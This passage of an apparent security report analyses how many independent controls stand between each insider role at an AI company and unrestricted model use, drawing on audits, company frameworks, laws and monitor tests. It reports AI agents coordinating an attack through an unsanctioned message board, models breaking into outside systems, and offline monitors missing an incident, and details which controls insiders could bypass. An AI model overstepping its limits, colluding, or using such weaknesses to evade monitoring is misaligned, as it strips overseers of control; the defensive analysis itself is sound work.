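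Neither repair helps against an executive whose orders obtain any approval, because neither affects the settings change. If the executive could not order the release approver to agree, the count would rise to one. For it to reach two, the code reviewer, the release approver and the second person would all have to be outside the executive's authority, and monitoring and the transfer limit would have to keep working. Without the second-person rule, the company would need to protect all five approvals from the executive's orders instead of three.

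### Incomplete repairs

The table assumes that the company carries out each repair fully, which can be hard. The US National Security Agency did not fully complete comparable measures even after a serious insider breach, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

An NSA contractor in Hawaii took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency responded with 40 security initiatives, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then visited four sites to examine seven initiatives that concerned privileged access, and found that the agency had effectively implemented two, partly implemented two and not effectively implemented three.

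Two of the seven resemble the invented company's repairs. The agency had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Inspectors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured sensitive equipment at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. It had also not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users' activities. The inspectors blamed the lack of a strategy for carrying out the initiatives and measuring whether they were complete.

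The NSA's two-person rule governed entry to rooms, while the invented company's governs actions on computer systems, but either can have gaps. Suppose the company moves monitoring and requires a second person for *A* and *T* but has not yet reached *W*. The company has done two-thirds of the work and cut the administrator's weak routes from three to one, but the administrator's count stays at one because the transfer limit is the only control between an administrator and the weights.

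Two incomplete repairs can together leave a route with no controls. Suppose the second-person rule covers *A* and *W* but not *T*, and the monitoring system ignores administrators' accounts. An administrator can then approve their own training job and use the retrained model unobserved, so the count is zero, even though a progress report might describe both repairs as mostly finished. The company should therefore recalculate the numbers using only the permissions and monitoring that are working now.

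### The assumptions behind the numbers

Each number depends on facts about the company that the letters don't show:

| Number | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Weakest route: 2 controls | There is no fifth route, and someone acts on the monitor's alerts in time |
| Smallest blocking set: 3 controls | The company can make each of these controls hold even against the people who run it |
| Separate layers: 2 | No shared system or event defeats controls in both |
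| Engineer: 2 controls, 3 people | The engineer cannot gain another role's permissions, and different people run *C* and *R* |
| Executive: the same as the engineer | Staff can refuse an order, and the executive has no special permissions |
| Analyst: 1 control, 2 people | One analyst can turn off monitoring without a colleague's agreement |
| Administrator before the extra permission: 1 control, 2 people | One administrator can approve their own requests but cannot change *X* |
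| Administrator with the extra permission: 0 controls, 1 person | Nobody notices the change to the monitoring group in time to reverse it |
| Executive with orders: 0 controls | Both the code reviewer and the release approver obey |
| Administrator after both repairs: 2 controls, 3 people | The second person is independent, checks each request and cannot be bypassed |

The last of these assumptions is worth varying because many companies allow emergency exceptions. NIST provides for an "audited override" of automated access controls in situations such as a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical work. The organisation defines the conditions in advance, specifies which roles may use the override, and records its use.

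Suppose the invented company lets administrators act without the second person during an outage. While the override is active, the administrator's count falls from two to one, and the collusion number is two. The analyst's numbers fall in the same way. These are the same numbers the company had when it had only moved monitoring. If the override also lets administrators edit the monitoring group, their count falls to zero.

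The audit record does not replace the missing control, because it doesn't stop the action. The company should report the administrator's count as one even though outages are rare, because an administrator can wait for an outage, or declare one if the rules allow it.

Requiring someone else to declare the emergency helps if that person runs neither monitoring nor the transfer limit. Outside a real outage, an administrator would then need either the second person's approval or a false declaration, and would still have to get past *M* or *X*. The count would return to two on ordinary days and stay at one during real outages. To keep it at two during outages as well, the company could drop the override and have a second approver on call at all hours.

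## What is publicly known about these controls inside AI companies

The numbers for the invented company depended on knowing who ran each of its seven controls and who could switch them off. Outsiders rarely know this about a real AI company. Developers publish the kinds of controls they use and sometimes which attackers they claim to withstand. An analyst could sketch an attack tree from this information, but could assign reliable values to very few of its leaves.

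### What companies say about their controls

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, has a short section on security. For the weights of unreleased models, OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. Only authorised personnel can reach the weights through an interface, and OpenAI monitors this access and limits its rate. The company screens employees and contractors and looks for unusual activity. It runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default.

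The list includes controls similar to two of the invented company's, the approval to open the weight store and the limit on outgoing transfers. But OpenAI does not say how many people must approve, whether the approvers share a manager, or who maintains the list of approvers. It says only that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access, so an analyst cannot count the log as a control. The framework does not mention guardrail-free models or describe controls on retraining jobs and settings changes, so it is much more informative about stolen weights than about the other kinds of route.

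Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, the standard it set for its more dangerous models, also include multi-party authorisation (approval by more than one person) and mandatory code review in production, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects statements from primary documents. The same plans describe four "layers" of safeguards on deployed models: access controls, classifiers that check exchanges as they happen, classifiers that check them later, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways to get round the models' refusals. The list does not show whether any of these controls covers every route to unrestricted use.

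Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers internal monitoring in separate sections on informal monitoring during ordinary work, automatic monitoring of its coding tool Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. The Claude Code monitoring is "offline", which normally means that it examines sessions afterwards. It may therefore catch an insider who needs a month of access, but it would not stop one who needs only an afternoon. Anthropic's reports also explain what its reduced-refusal models are for, so an analyst can tell that this route exists but not who has access to them.

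### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI gave more detail after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. The company now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code, and it has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program holds all the time. If an engineer must now get someone's approval for a permission they used to hold, the number of controls on that step rises from zero to one.

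OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that an attacker who took over one workload or supporting service would still have to defeat another control to reach the internet or another internal network. This comes close to a published count, because it implies at least two controls on the route. However, the claim is about attacks that start from a compromised AI workload. OpenAI does not say which controls an administrator who can change the network settings would have to defeat.

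OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as the one it calls Sol. It also monitors every use of Astra with tools. Previously, it monitored the workloads it considered most risky. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

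Alerting three teams makes it harder for one person to suppress a warning. But an hour, though short compared with the time needed to retrain a model, is long enough to get answers to a few questions, so the monitor might count as a control on the retraining route but not on the questioning route. OpenAI also does not say who can exempt a run from monitoring, and the number of controls a human insider faces depends on that.

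In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and OpenAI kept them paused until they did. The pause avoids leaving insiders a running workload that lacks the new controls.

### Which insiders the security standards cover

AI companies often describe their security with levels from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders or criminal syndicates.

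These levels rank attackers by what they can do, so two companies at the same level may have different numbers of controls between an administrator and the weights. Because the levels concern theft, a company could also reach SL4 and still let one reviewer approve a settings change that gives an insider unrestricted use of a model on the company's own computers.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which contained the standard, defined a sophisticated insider as one who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. An ordinary researcher with no special skill in espionage could meet that definition, so the standard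 left out many of the roles that are likely to have the lowest control counts.

Anthropic may still have had controls on these people, but the exclusion meant that it did not claim those controls would be enough. An explicit exclusion is more useful to an analyst than a vague promise to address insider threats.

Anthropic has since changed its policy, which now requires security to protect against insider threats, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy also recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked for something close to this in their report on AI-enabled coups, but the policy only recommends protection against chief executives and doesn't require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in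 July, lists its recommendations for the industry in a separate section. Outsiders should therefore not assume that any company has controls that would stop its own chief executive.

### What outside assessors can see

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

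METR had worked under much tighter terms before this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Under the new arrangement, METR saw more. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

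OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
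| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

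The limits on publication matter more for a count of controls than for a test of a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

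Some of the most important inputs to a count come from conversations with staff. For example, the number of controls on the chief executive depends on whether staff can refuse an order, which no configuration file records. An assessor might learn from six engineers that nobody has ever refused, but be unable to publish this without the company's agreement.

The planned work at OpenAI concerns how models behave and whether anyone would notice, and METR's October assessment at Anthropic concerned how much AI speeds up research. Neither company has announced an assessment of which employees could obtain unrestricted use of a model. The assessors do seem interested in the controls around models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls, such as whether monitors cover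 every deployment, as on the model. The terms of embedded evaluation could still change, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

These evaluators are insiders too, and a company should give them their own row in its table. Companies have considered the risk they pose, mainly to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

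### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, and how they manage risks from internal use. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. They may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe in general terms what they removed and why.

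The law therefore treats insiders as a danger to the weights, but it does not require companies to disclose how many people must approve access or to describe each role separately. For internal use, it specifically mentions the risk that a model evades oversight, as does OpenAI's framework in explaining how far it applies to internal models. A company could describe that risk thoroughly and write almost nothing about an employee who uses a model without guardrails and without permission.

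*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, finds similar duties in New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice. All three require developers to carry out plans for managing risks from internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Those audits will help count the controls only if they examine who can change each control as well as whether it exists.

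### Proposals for reports and internal audits

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format for reports on internal use that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They point out that internal use can start long before the public hears of a model. For example, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

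The proposal treats insiders as a separate threat and includes indicators for them. These would mainly be submitted to regulators confidentially, while other indicators would go into the public summary. A count of controls by role would fit well among the confidential indicators. A regulator could compare it with the previous report and ask why the number for a role had fallen.

Companies could also check the count themselves. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recommend a team that reports directly to the board, as internal auditors do at banks and listed companies. The team could examine access controls, logging, the protection of weights and "override controls", the rules on who may set a safeguard aside. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered the organisation's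 controls as a whole. Companies had mostly commissioned tests of particular models and obtained general security certificates.

Reporting to the board is useful here because the table includes the chief executive, and an ordinary security team would have to report to its own boss that the boss's count of controls is zero. Auditors would still struggle to stay independent at a company whose founder dominates the board, and Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that raises this problem with founder-led firms.

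Gomez and colleagues rate audits of access controls and monitoring as staying current longer than audits of models, because those systems change more slowly. I think the systems do change slowly, but the control counts can change quickly. At the invented company, a single group permission took the administrator from one control to none, while every monitoring and approval tool stayed the same. An annual audit could easily miss a change like that. Continuous auditing, which Gomez and colleagues list as an option, would suit a count better, perhaps with a full review by people once or twice a year.

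### What an outsider would still need

No frontier developer appears to have published a count of controls by role. Suppose an outsider tried to work one out from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework:

| Fact the count needs | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Whether guardrail-free models exist, and for how long | Nothing |
| The controls on each route | Several for weights, but none specifically for retraining or settings changes |
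| How many people must approve, and who they are | "Multi-party approval", without a number or positions |
| Who can switch off or reconfigure each control | Nothing |
| What the controls share, such as a login system or an administrator | Nothing |
| Who can waive a control in an emergency or by order | Nothing |
| Whether the controls work today | A list of the kinds of test and certification, without the results |

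The framework was not meant to supply these facts, and OpenAI has published other documents. The gaps still matter because the same public description can fit very different companies. The invented company could have said that it limited access to authorised staff, monitored usage, reviewed code and restricted outgoing transfers. That would have been equally true when an administrator's count was one, after the extra permission cut it to zero, and after both repairs raised it to two.

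Some of the missing facts are much easier to disclose than others. For example, a company could say, without naming anyone, how many people must approve access to a guardrail-free model and whether its chief executive can waive that rule. Outsiders would learn more from those two facts than from another page listing types of controls.

### Whether publishing a count would help attackers

A company would be foolish to publish its privilege graph, which shows every route to unrestricted model use and the people who could open it. Publishing even a table of counts by role is risky. The second invented company's table, before the company made its repairs, showed that an administrator needed one accomplice and an engineer needed two, so a foreign intelligence agency reading it would try to recruit an administrator.

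Secrecy protects less against a company's own staff than against outsiders. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company removed text from the public version if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it was commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify revealing it. Anthropic made the removed text available to its technical employees. This is reasonable, since they are the people most likely to notice a mistake, but it also means that the employees who pose the insider risk can see the full version.

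A company that shows its diagram to few people is also more likely to miss routes and so overestimate its security. Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and complains that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. A count of controls with published definitions would be one such claim.

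A reasonable compromise is to publish a minimum for the whole company and keep the table private. The company might state that on a certain date at least two independent controls applied to every role, including the chief executive's, and name the assessor who checked. This would not identify a route to unrestricted use or the role with the fewest controls. The company would also have to publish what it means by unrestricted use and whether it assumes that staff can refuse orders, because either can change the count.

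If the company publishes a statement every quarter and then misses one, readers will guess that the number has fallen while the weakness is still unfixed. Publishing each statement six months late would give the company time to fix it. Companies can already disclose serious weaknesses after fixing them, and the public knows that one flag controlled two of Anthropic's safeguards because the company disclosed it in a Risk Report, as The Next Web describes.

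Someone outside the company still has to see the whole table, because otherwise the public has only the company's word that its statement is accurate. METR (2026) is a precedent. Its reviewers read the unredacted sabotage report and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. But every copy of a table adds people who could leak it, and a regulator that collected one from each developer would become an attractive target. It would be safer for inspectors to read each table on the company's premises, using its equipment, and take away only their conclusions.

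## Routes the model leaves out and numbers it gets wrong

An inspector can check the arithmetic in a company's table of counts in an afternoon, but checking the diagram behind the table is much harder. The diagram may omit routes, permissions may have changed since it was drawn, and a weak control adds as much to the count as a strong one. Most of these errors make a company look safer than it is.

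### Routes that nobody drew

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyberattack capabilities, and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices.

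Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment.

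This may not have been unrestricted model use, since the model could still refuse requests and Anthropic could still log them. But a privilege graph of Anthropic's own accounts and groups would probably have lacked the route, because the route ran through another company's staff and systems. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Each of their roles is a possible starting point. An analyst should not count a secret address as a control if people who know the company's habits can guess it.

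Two other cases from 2026 involved connections that were not supposed to exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated an attack through an unsanctioned message board. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration connected cybersecurity tests to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. In four incidents, the company's models broke into other organisations' systems.

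Those tests also ran in an outside partner's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had spent months hardening its own systems but had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". An analyst looking for missing routes should therefore start at the boundary with other companies and give vendors' staff their own rows in the table.

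The next step is to list every version of every model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an inventory that includes helpful-only models, models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, models for internal jobs, and variants with looser safeguards for security work. It notes that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report appears to group variants under the parent model's name. Each variant needs its own entry in a count of controls, because two versions of one model can have quite different controls.

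A company can then compare the diagram with what people did. The analyst takes a month of records from the guardrail-free model and looks for each use's route on the diagram. If there isn't one, the diagram is missing an arrow. But the records may also be incomplete. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised internet activity and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set later, when a request from METR made them collect the same records for a different purpose, and one of the transcripts contained the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

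*Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) describes a more formal check. It models the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them, then tests how well the steps below each node of an attack tree match the node's goal in that model. This can reveal a missing alternative only if the system model contains it, so a model of Anthropic's own servers would still have left out the vendor.

### Permissions that change after the drawing

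If 200 people at a company hold relevant permissions and each person's permissions change twice a year, there are 400 changes a year, or about 100 between quarterly reviews. Any one of those changes could open a route.

Franqueira and van Eck note that people accumulate privileges and that the permission system doesn't always reflect a change of job. The risks in their bank example include a dismissed manager who gets in through a spare account and a manager who shares a password in an emergency. If the company redraws the graph from its systems every night, it will pick up the accumulated privileges and perhaps the spare account, but not the shared password, because no system records that one person is using another's.

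AI companies change especially fast. By early April 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff used autonomous agents on a scale traditional access controls were not built for. Every new agent account can add arrows that nobody has reviewed.

Duggan and Scharmer of Sandia National Laboratories, which does security research for the US government, give a useful rule for emergency access in *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat*. An analyst modelling a nuclear site may leave out any barrier that an insider could defeat only in the way an outsider would, but must keep it if the insider might ever get temporary or emergency access through it. The paper also treats temporary unescorted access as equivalent to permanent authorisation. An AI company that followed this rule would draw every dormant exception, such as the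 second invented company's emergency override, as if it were active.

The company can also change its permissions so that the graph goes out of date more slowly. For example, Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts that can always reach the systems holding its weights or customer data. If a permission expires after a day, nobody has to remember to remove it. The analyst has to ask people about arrangements that no system records, such as the shared password. A good question is how they got their work done during the last few outages.

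### Authority that no permission records

Duggan and Scharmer point out that an insider may have authority over people, procedures, equipment or the protected material. A privilege graph covers authority over equipment and material fairly well, because systems record who can change a setting or open a file. It usually leaves out authority over people and procedures, which is most of what a chief executive has.

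In the worked example, the chief executive could order any approval, but monitoring and the transfer limit still stood in the way because neither depended on approval. That was generous to the company, because someone employs the monitoring analysts and decides what they monitor. The analyst can add an arrow for each power:

| Executive's power | Where the arrow leads | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
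| Give an order | Each approval | The approver's willingness to refuse |
| Reassign a reviewer | Every control the reviewer runs | Anyone who must agree to the replacement |
| Rewrite a rule | Every control that exists because of the rule | Anyone who must agree to the change |
| Dismiss an objector | The objector's control, by way of a successor | Employment procedures, and colleagues who ask questions |

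Suppose the company forbids its chief executive from giving orders to the code reviewer or the release approver, so that a settings change appears to have two controls. Both people work in the same department, and the chief executive could appoint a compliant head who orders both approvals. The executive's count for that route is one if the board must consent to the appointment and zero if nobody has to, even though no permission has changed and the rule against giving orders still applies.

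How much these arrows matter depends on what colleagues do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect colleagues to notice and resist the removal of a safeguard. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, describe a case in which colleagues did not resist. At the Russian plant Elektrokhimpribor, the director of stable isotope production worked with the deputy head of finance and several engineers, chemists and technicians to divert 5–10% of an isotope solution, adding distilled water to hide the loss. Other workers knew but said nothing, reasoning that there was no other way to make money.

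That was one of seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites that Camp and Williams examined. None of the sites had a strong culture of reporting. They also examined ten espionage cases. Three involved a strong reporting culture, and two of those three ended well for the investigators. These samples are very small. They also include only people who went ahead, so we cannot tell from them how often a refusal stopped a plan early.

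A company should therefore assign the executive a range of counts, as in the worked example, and look for evidence that would narrow it. If approvers have refused senior people before and kept their jobs, the higher count is more believable. If nobody can remember a refusal, the company should assume the lower count when planning.

### Controls of unequal strength

A count treats a distracted colleague's signature and a careful inventory as equal. Durán and Wyss (2011), in *Human Reliability-Based MC&A Methods for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Protecting Nuclear Material*, estimated how far apart such checks might be. They took error rates from a handbook on nuclear power plant operators and matched them to the checks that staff make on nuclear material:

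| Type of check | Estimated chance of missing a problem |
|---|---|
| Measuring material or taking an inventory | 1% |
| A one-off check after something has raised suspicion | 5% |
| A routine check against written records | 10% |
| A second person checking a colleague's routine work | 50% |

If failures are independent, two checks of the last type both miss a problem 25% of the time, and two inventories both miss it 0.01% of the time. Either pair would add two to the count of controls, despite the 2,500-fold difference. Many approvals at an AI company resemble the last row, since one person glances at another's routine request. The rates describe operators who overlook honest mistakes, and someone trying to deceive the checker may evade detection more often.

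Repeating a check adds less than it seems to, because someone who has missed a problem once tends to miss it again. Durán and Wyss use this formula:

P(miss again) = (1 + *a* × P(previous miss)) / (1 + *a*)

A very large *a* means each check is independent, and zero means a check that has failed once will always fail. In their example, a daily check has a 2% chance of finding missing material on the first day. Over 30 days, independent checks would find it about 45% of the time, compared with about 13% under moderate dependence (*a* = 6) and about 4% under high dependence (*a* = 1). An AI company that has the same person review the same logs every day should expect a similar drop in detection.

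People can also undo a good automated check. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. A diagram would show a monitor followed by a human decision, but not that the reviewers were dismissing valid warnings.

Counting a control that detects as equal to one that prevents is a larger error. An approval requirement blocks a step until someone agrees to it, whereas a monitor lets the step proceed and helps only if the defender detects it in time. Durán and Wyss calculate the chance of detecting a theft in time by multiplying, for each day, the probability that the theft is first detected that day by the probability that the material is still on site, then adding up the results.

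Suppose an AI company reviews its training jobs every evening, and each review has an independent 50% chance of spotting an unauthorised job. If an insider's retraining job runs long enough for three reviews, the company has an 87.5% chance of catching it before it finishes. But if the insider needs only a few hours with a guardrail-free model, and gets them between two reviews, the company has no chance of stopping the misuse through these reviews.

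Anthropic tested several monitors on three of its incidents, and the results show how much the single word "monitoring" can cover:

| Monitor | When it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Before an action takes effect | Caught these behaviours reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | During the exchange | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous work in Claude Code | Before an action takes effect | Would have blocked two of the three |
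| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Afterwards | Missed the incident that worried Anthropic most |

The offline monitors missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as a simulation. All these tests were retrospective, and Anthropic built some of the monitors after the incidents, so the monitors may do worse on a new kind of attack.

For most companies, grading the controls would be enough. The analyst marks each control as preventing a step, detecting it in time to stop it, or detecting it afterwards, and reports the number of controls in each grade. The second invented company's route to its guardrail-free model has an access approval and a monitor, so the route's entry would change from "2" to "1 that prevents, 1 that detects in time", or to "1 that prevents, 1 that detects afterwards" for an insider who only wants a few answers.

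### Whether path analysis is worth the trouble

Duggan and Scharmer report that some people in nuclear security consider detailed analysis of insiders' routes "very cumbersome with little benefit". The standard method was designed for outsiders who have to cross a series of barriers, each with a chance of detecting them and a delay. The analyst sets both figures to zero wherever an insider normally has access, which leaves little to analyse except entry control. The method also leaves out procedures such as the two-person rule, although most measures against insiders are procedures. Duran (2012), in *Probabilistic basis and assessment methodology for effectiveness of protecting nuclear materials*, agrees that physical protection does very little against insiders and argues that recurring checks on the material matter more.

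Duggan and Scharmer propose a simpler method in five steps:

1. Group people by what they can reach.
2. List the targets and the ways an insider could attack them, including attacks on the security system itself, such as the central alarm station.
3. Work outwards from each target and choose technical measures.
4. Do the same for procedures.
5. Protect similar targets in the same way across the site.

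Their method gives no probability of success, because they think procedures cannot be tested often enough to produce statistics. Durán and Wyss, at the same laboratory, had tried to supply those statistics a year earlier. The handbook's rates are explicit, but nobody has tested them against thieves, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

The complaint applies less to a count of controls, which includes approvals and needs no probabilities. It still applies to an analyst who spends months refining a diagram that nobody uses. The five steps are a good way to gather the facts quickly, and the last step would keep a company from guarding its main guardrail-free model closely while leaving an older copy exposed. But Duggan and Scharmer mainly aim to stop one person acting alone, and their method produces no number that a company could compare before and after a change. A company could use their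 steps to gather the facts and then count the controls.

Camp and Williams draw on counterintelligence, which pays more attention to people than to paths. One of their cases is Glenn Michael Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union. Souther came in at odd hours to a facility that kept no record of entries or exits, and in nearly a decade no colleague reported anything. Investigators discounted a warning from his former wife. A privilege graph can't represent this kind of evidence, so a company needs another way to collect it.

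### How far analysts agree

Researchers know little about how complete attack trees are. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 people and found that they understood such trees well, but reading a tree is easier than noticing what is missing from it. According to *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022), analysts have justified how they break goals into steps only through human review. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) reports that threat modelling more broadly also relies on comparison with human judgement, and that researchers have not systematically tested its results against known weaknesses. Human review will not catch an omission if the reviewer overlooks the same attacks as the analyst.

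An experiment on a related task suggests that one person finds only a small part of what is there. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with permission in order to find their weaknesses, worked in 20 matched pairs. One member of each pair could use a language model:

| | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
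| Distinct findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Found only by this group | 58 | 16 |

The two groups together found 120 distinct problems. The average tester found about 13% of them with a language model and 5% without. Of the 16 problems that only the unaided group found, 11 were rated high or critical. Some of the difference between the groups' findings may be luck, since testers within each group also found different problems. Even so, a company that replaced its unaided analysts with a language model would risk missing serious problems.

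The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both groups missed. Biologists estimate animal populations by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same calculation here gives 104 × 62 ÷ 46, or about 140 problems, so both groups missed about 20. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the groups' findings are independent, and both groups tend to miss the hardest problems. Two analysts who draw an attack tree separately can use the same formula. If one lists 20 minimal attack sets, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimate is 30, so at least five are probably missing.

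Language models can now draft the trees as well. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that reads an application's source code, identifies threats and draws an attack tree for each. Across seven applications, it averaged 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. People could not easily draw that many steps in one diagram. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018) says that hand-made trees rarely exceed 100 nodes because larger ones quickly become incomprehensible.

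A panel of language models scored ThreatForest's threats, trees and proposed defences between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. A single request to the same underlying model matched or beat ThreatForest on the quality of individual items, but covered less. Leo and colleagues say that experts must review the output before anyone relies on it. A more basic limit for this report is that the system assumes attackers come from outside. Source code also doesn't show who can dismiss a reviewer or who acts as an approver's deputy.

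Other tests measure the usefulness of drafts more than their completeness. *SynAT* (2026) generated 121 attack trees from online discussions, and security analysts rejected 19. Of those, 13 duplicated entries in Huawei's database and six were hard to understand. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), five models drew graphs of the same attack exercise. Their graphs had four to eight nodes, while a human expert's had nine. The smallest graph was too simple to be useful, but most of the others contained the essential information, and newer models would probably do better.

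Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models all rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), estimates from experts simulated by a language model varied less than those from real experts, perhaps only because the simulated experts were less diverse. A sensible procedure is for two people to draw their trees separately, without AI, before a model suggests additions. The two then accept or reject each addition and write down why.

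### Accomplices whom AI can replace

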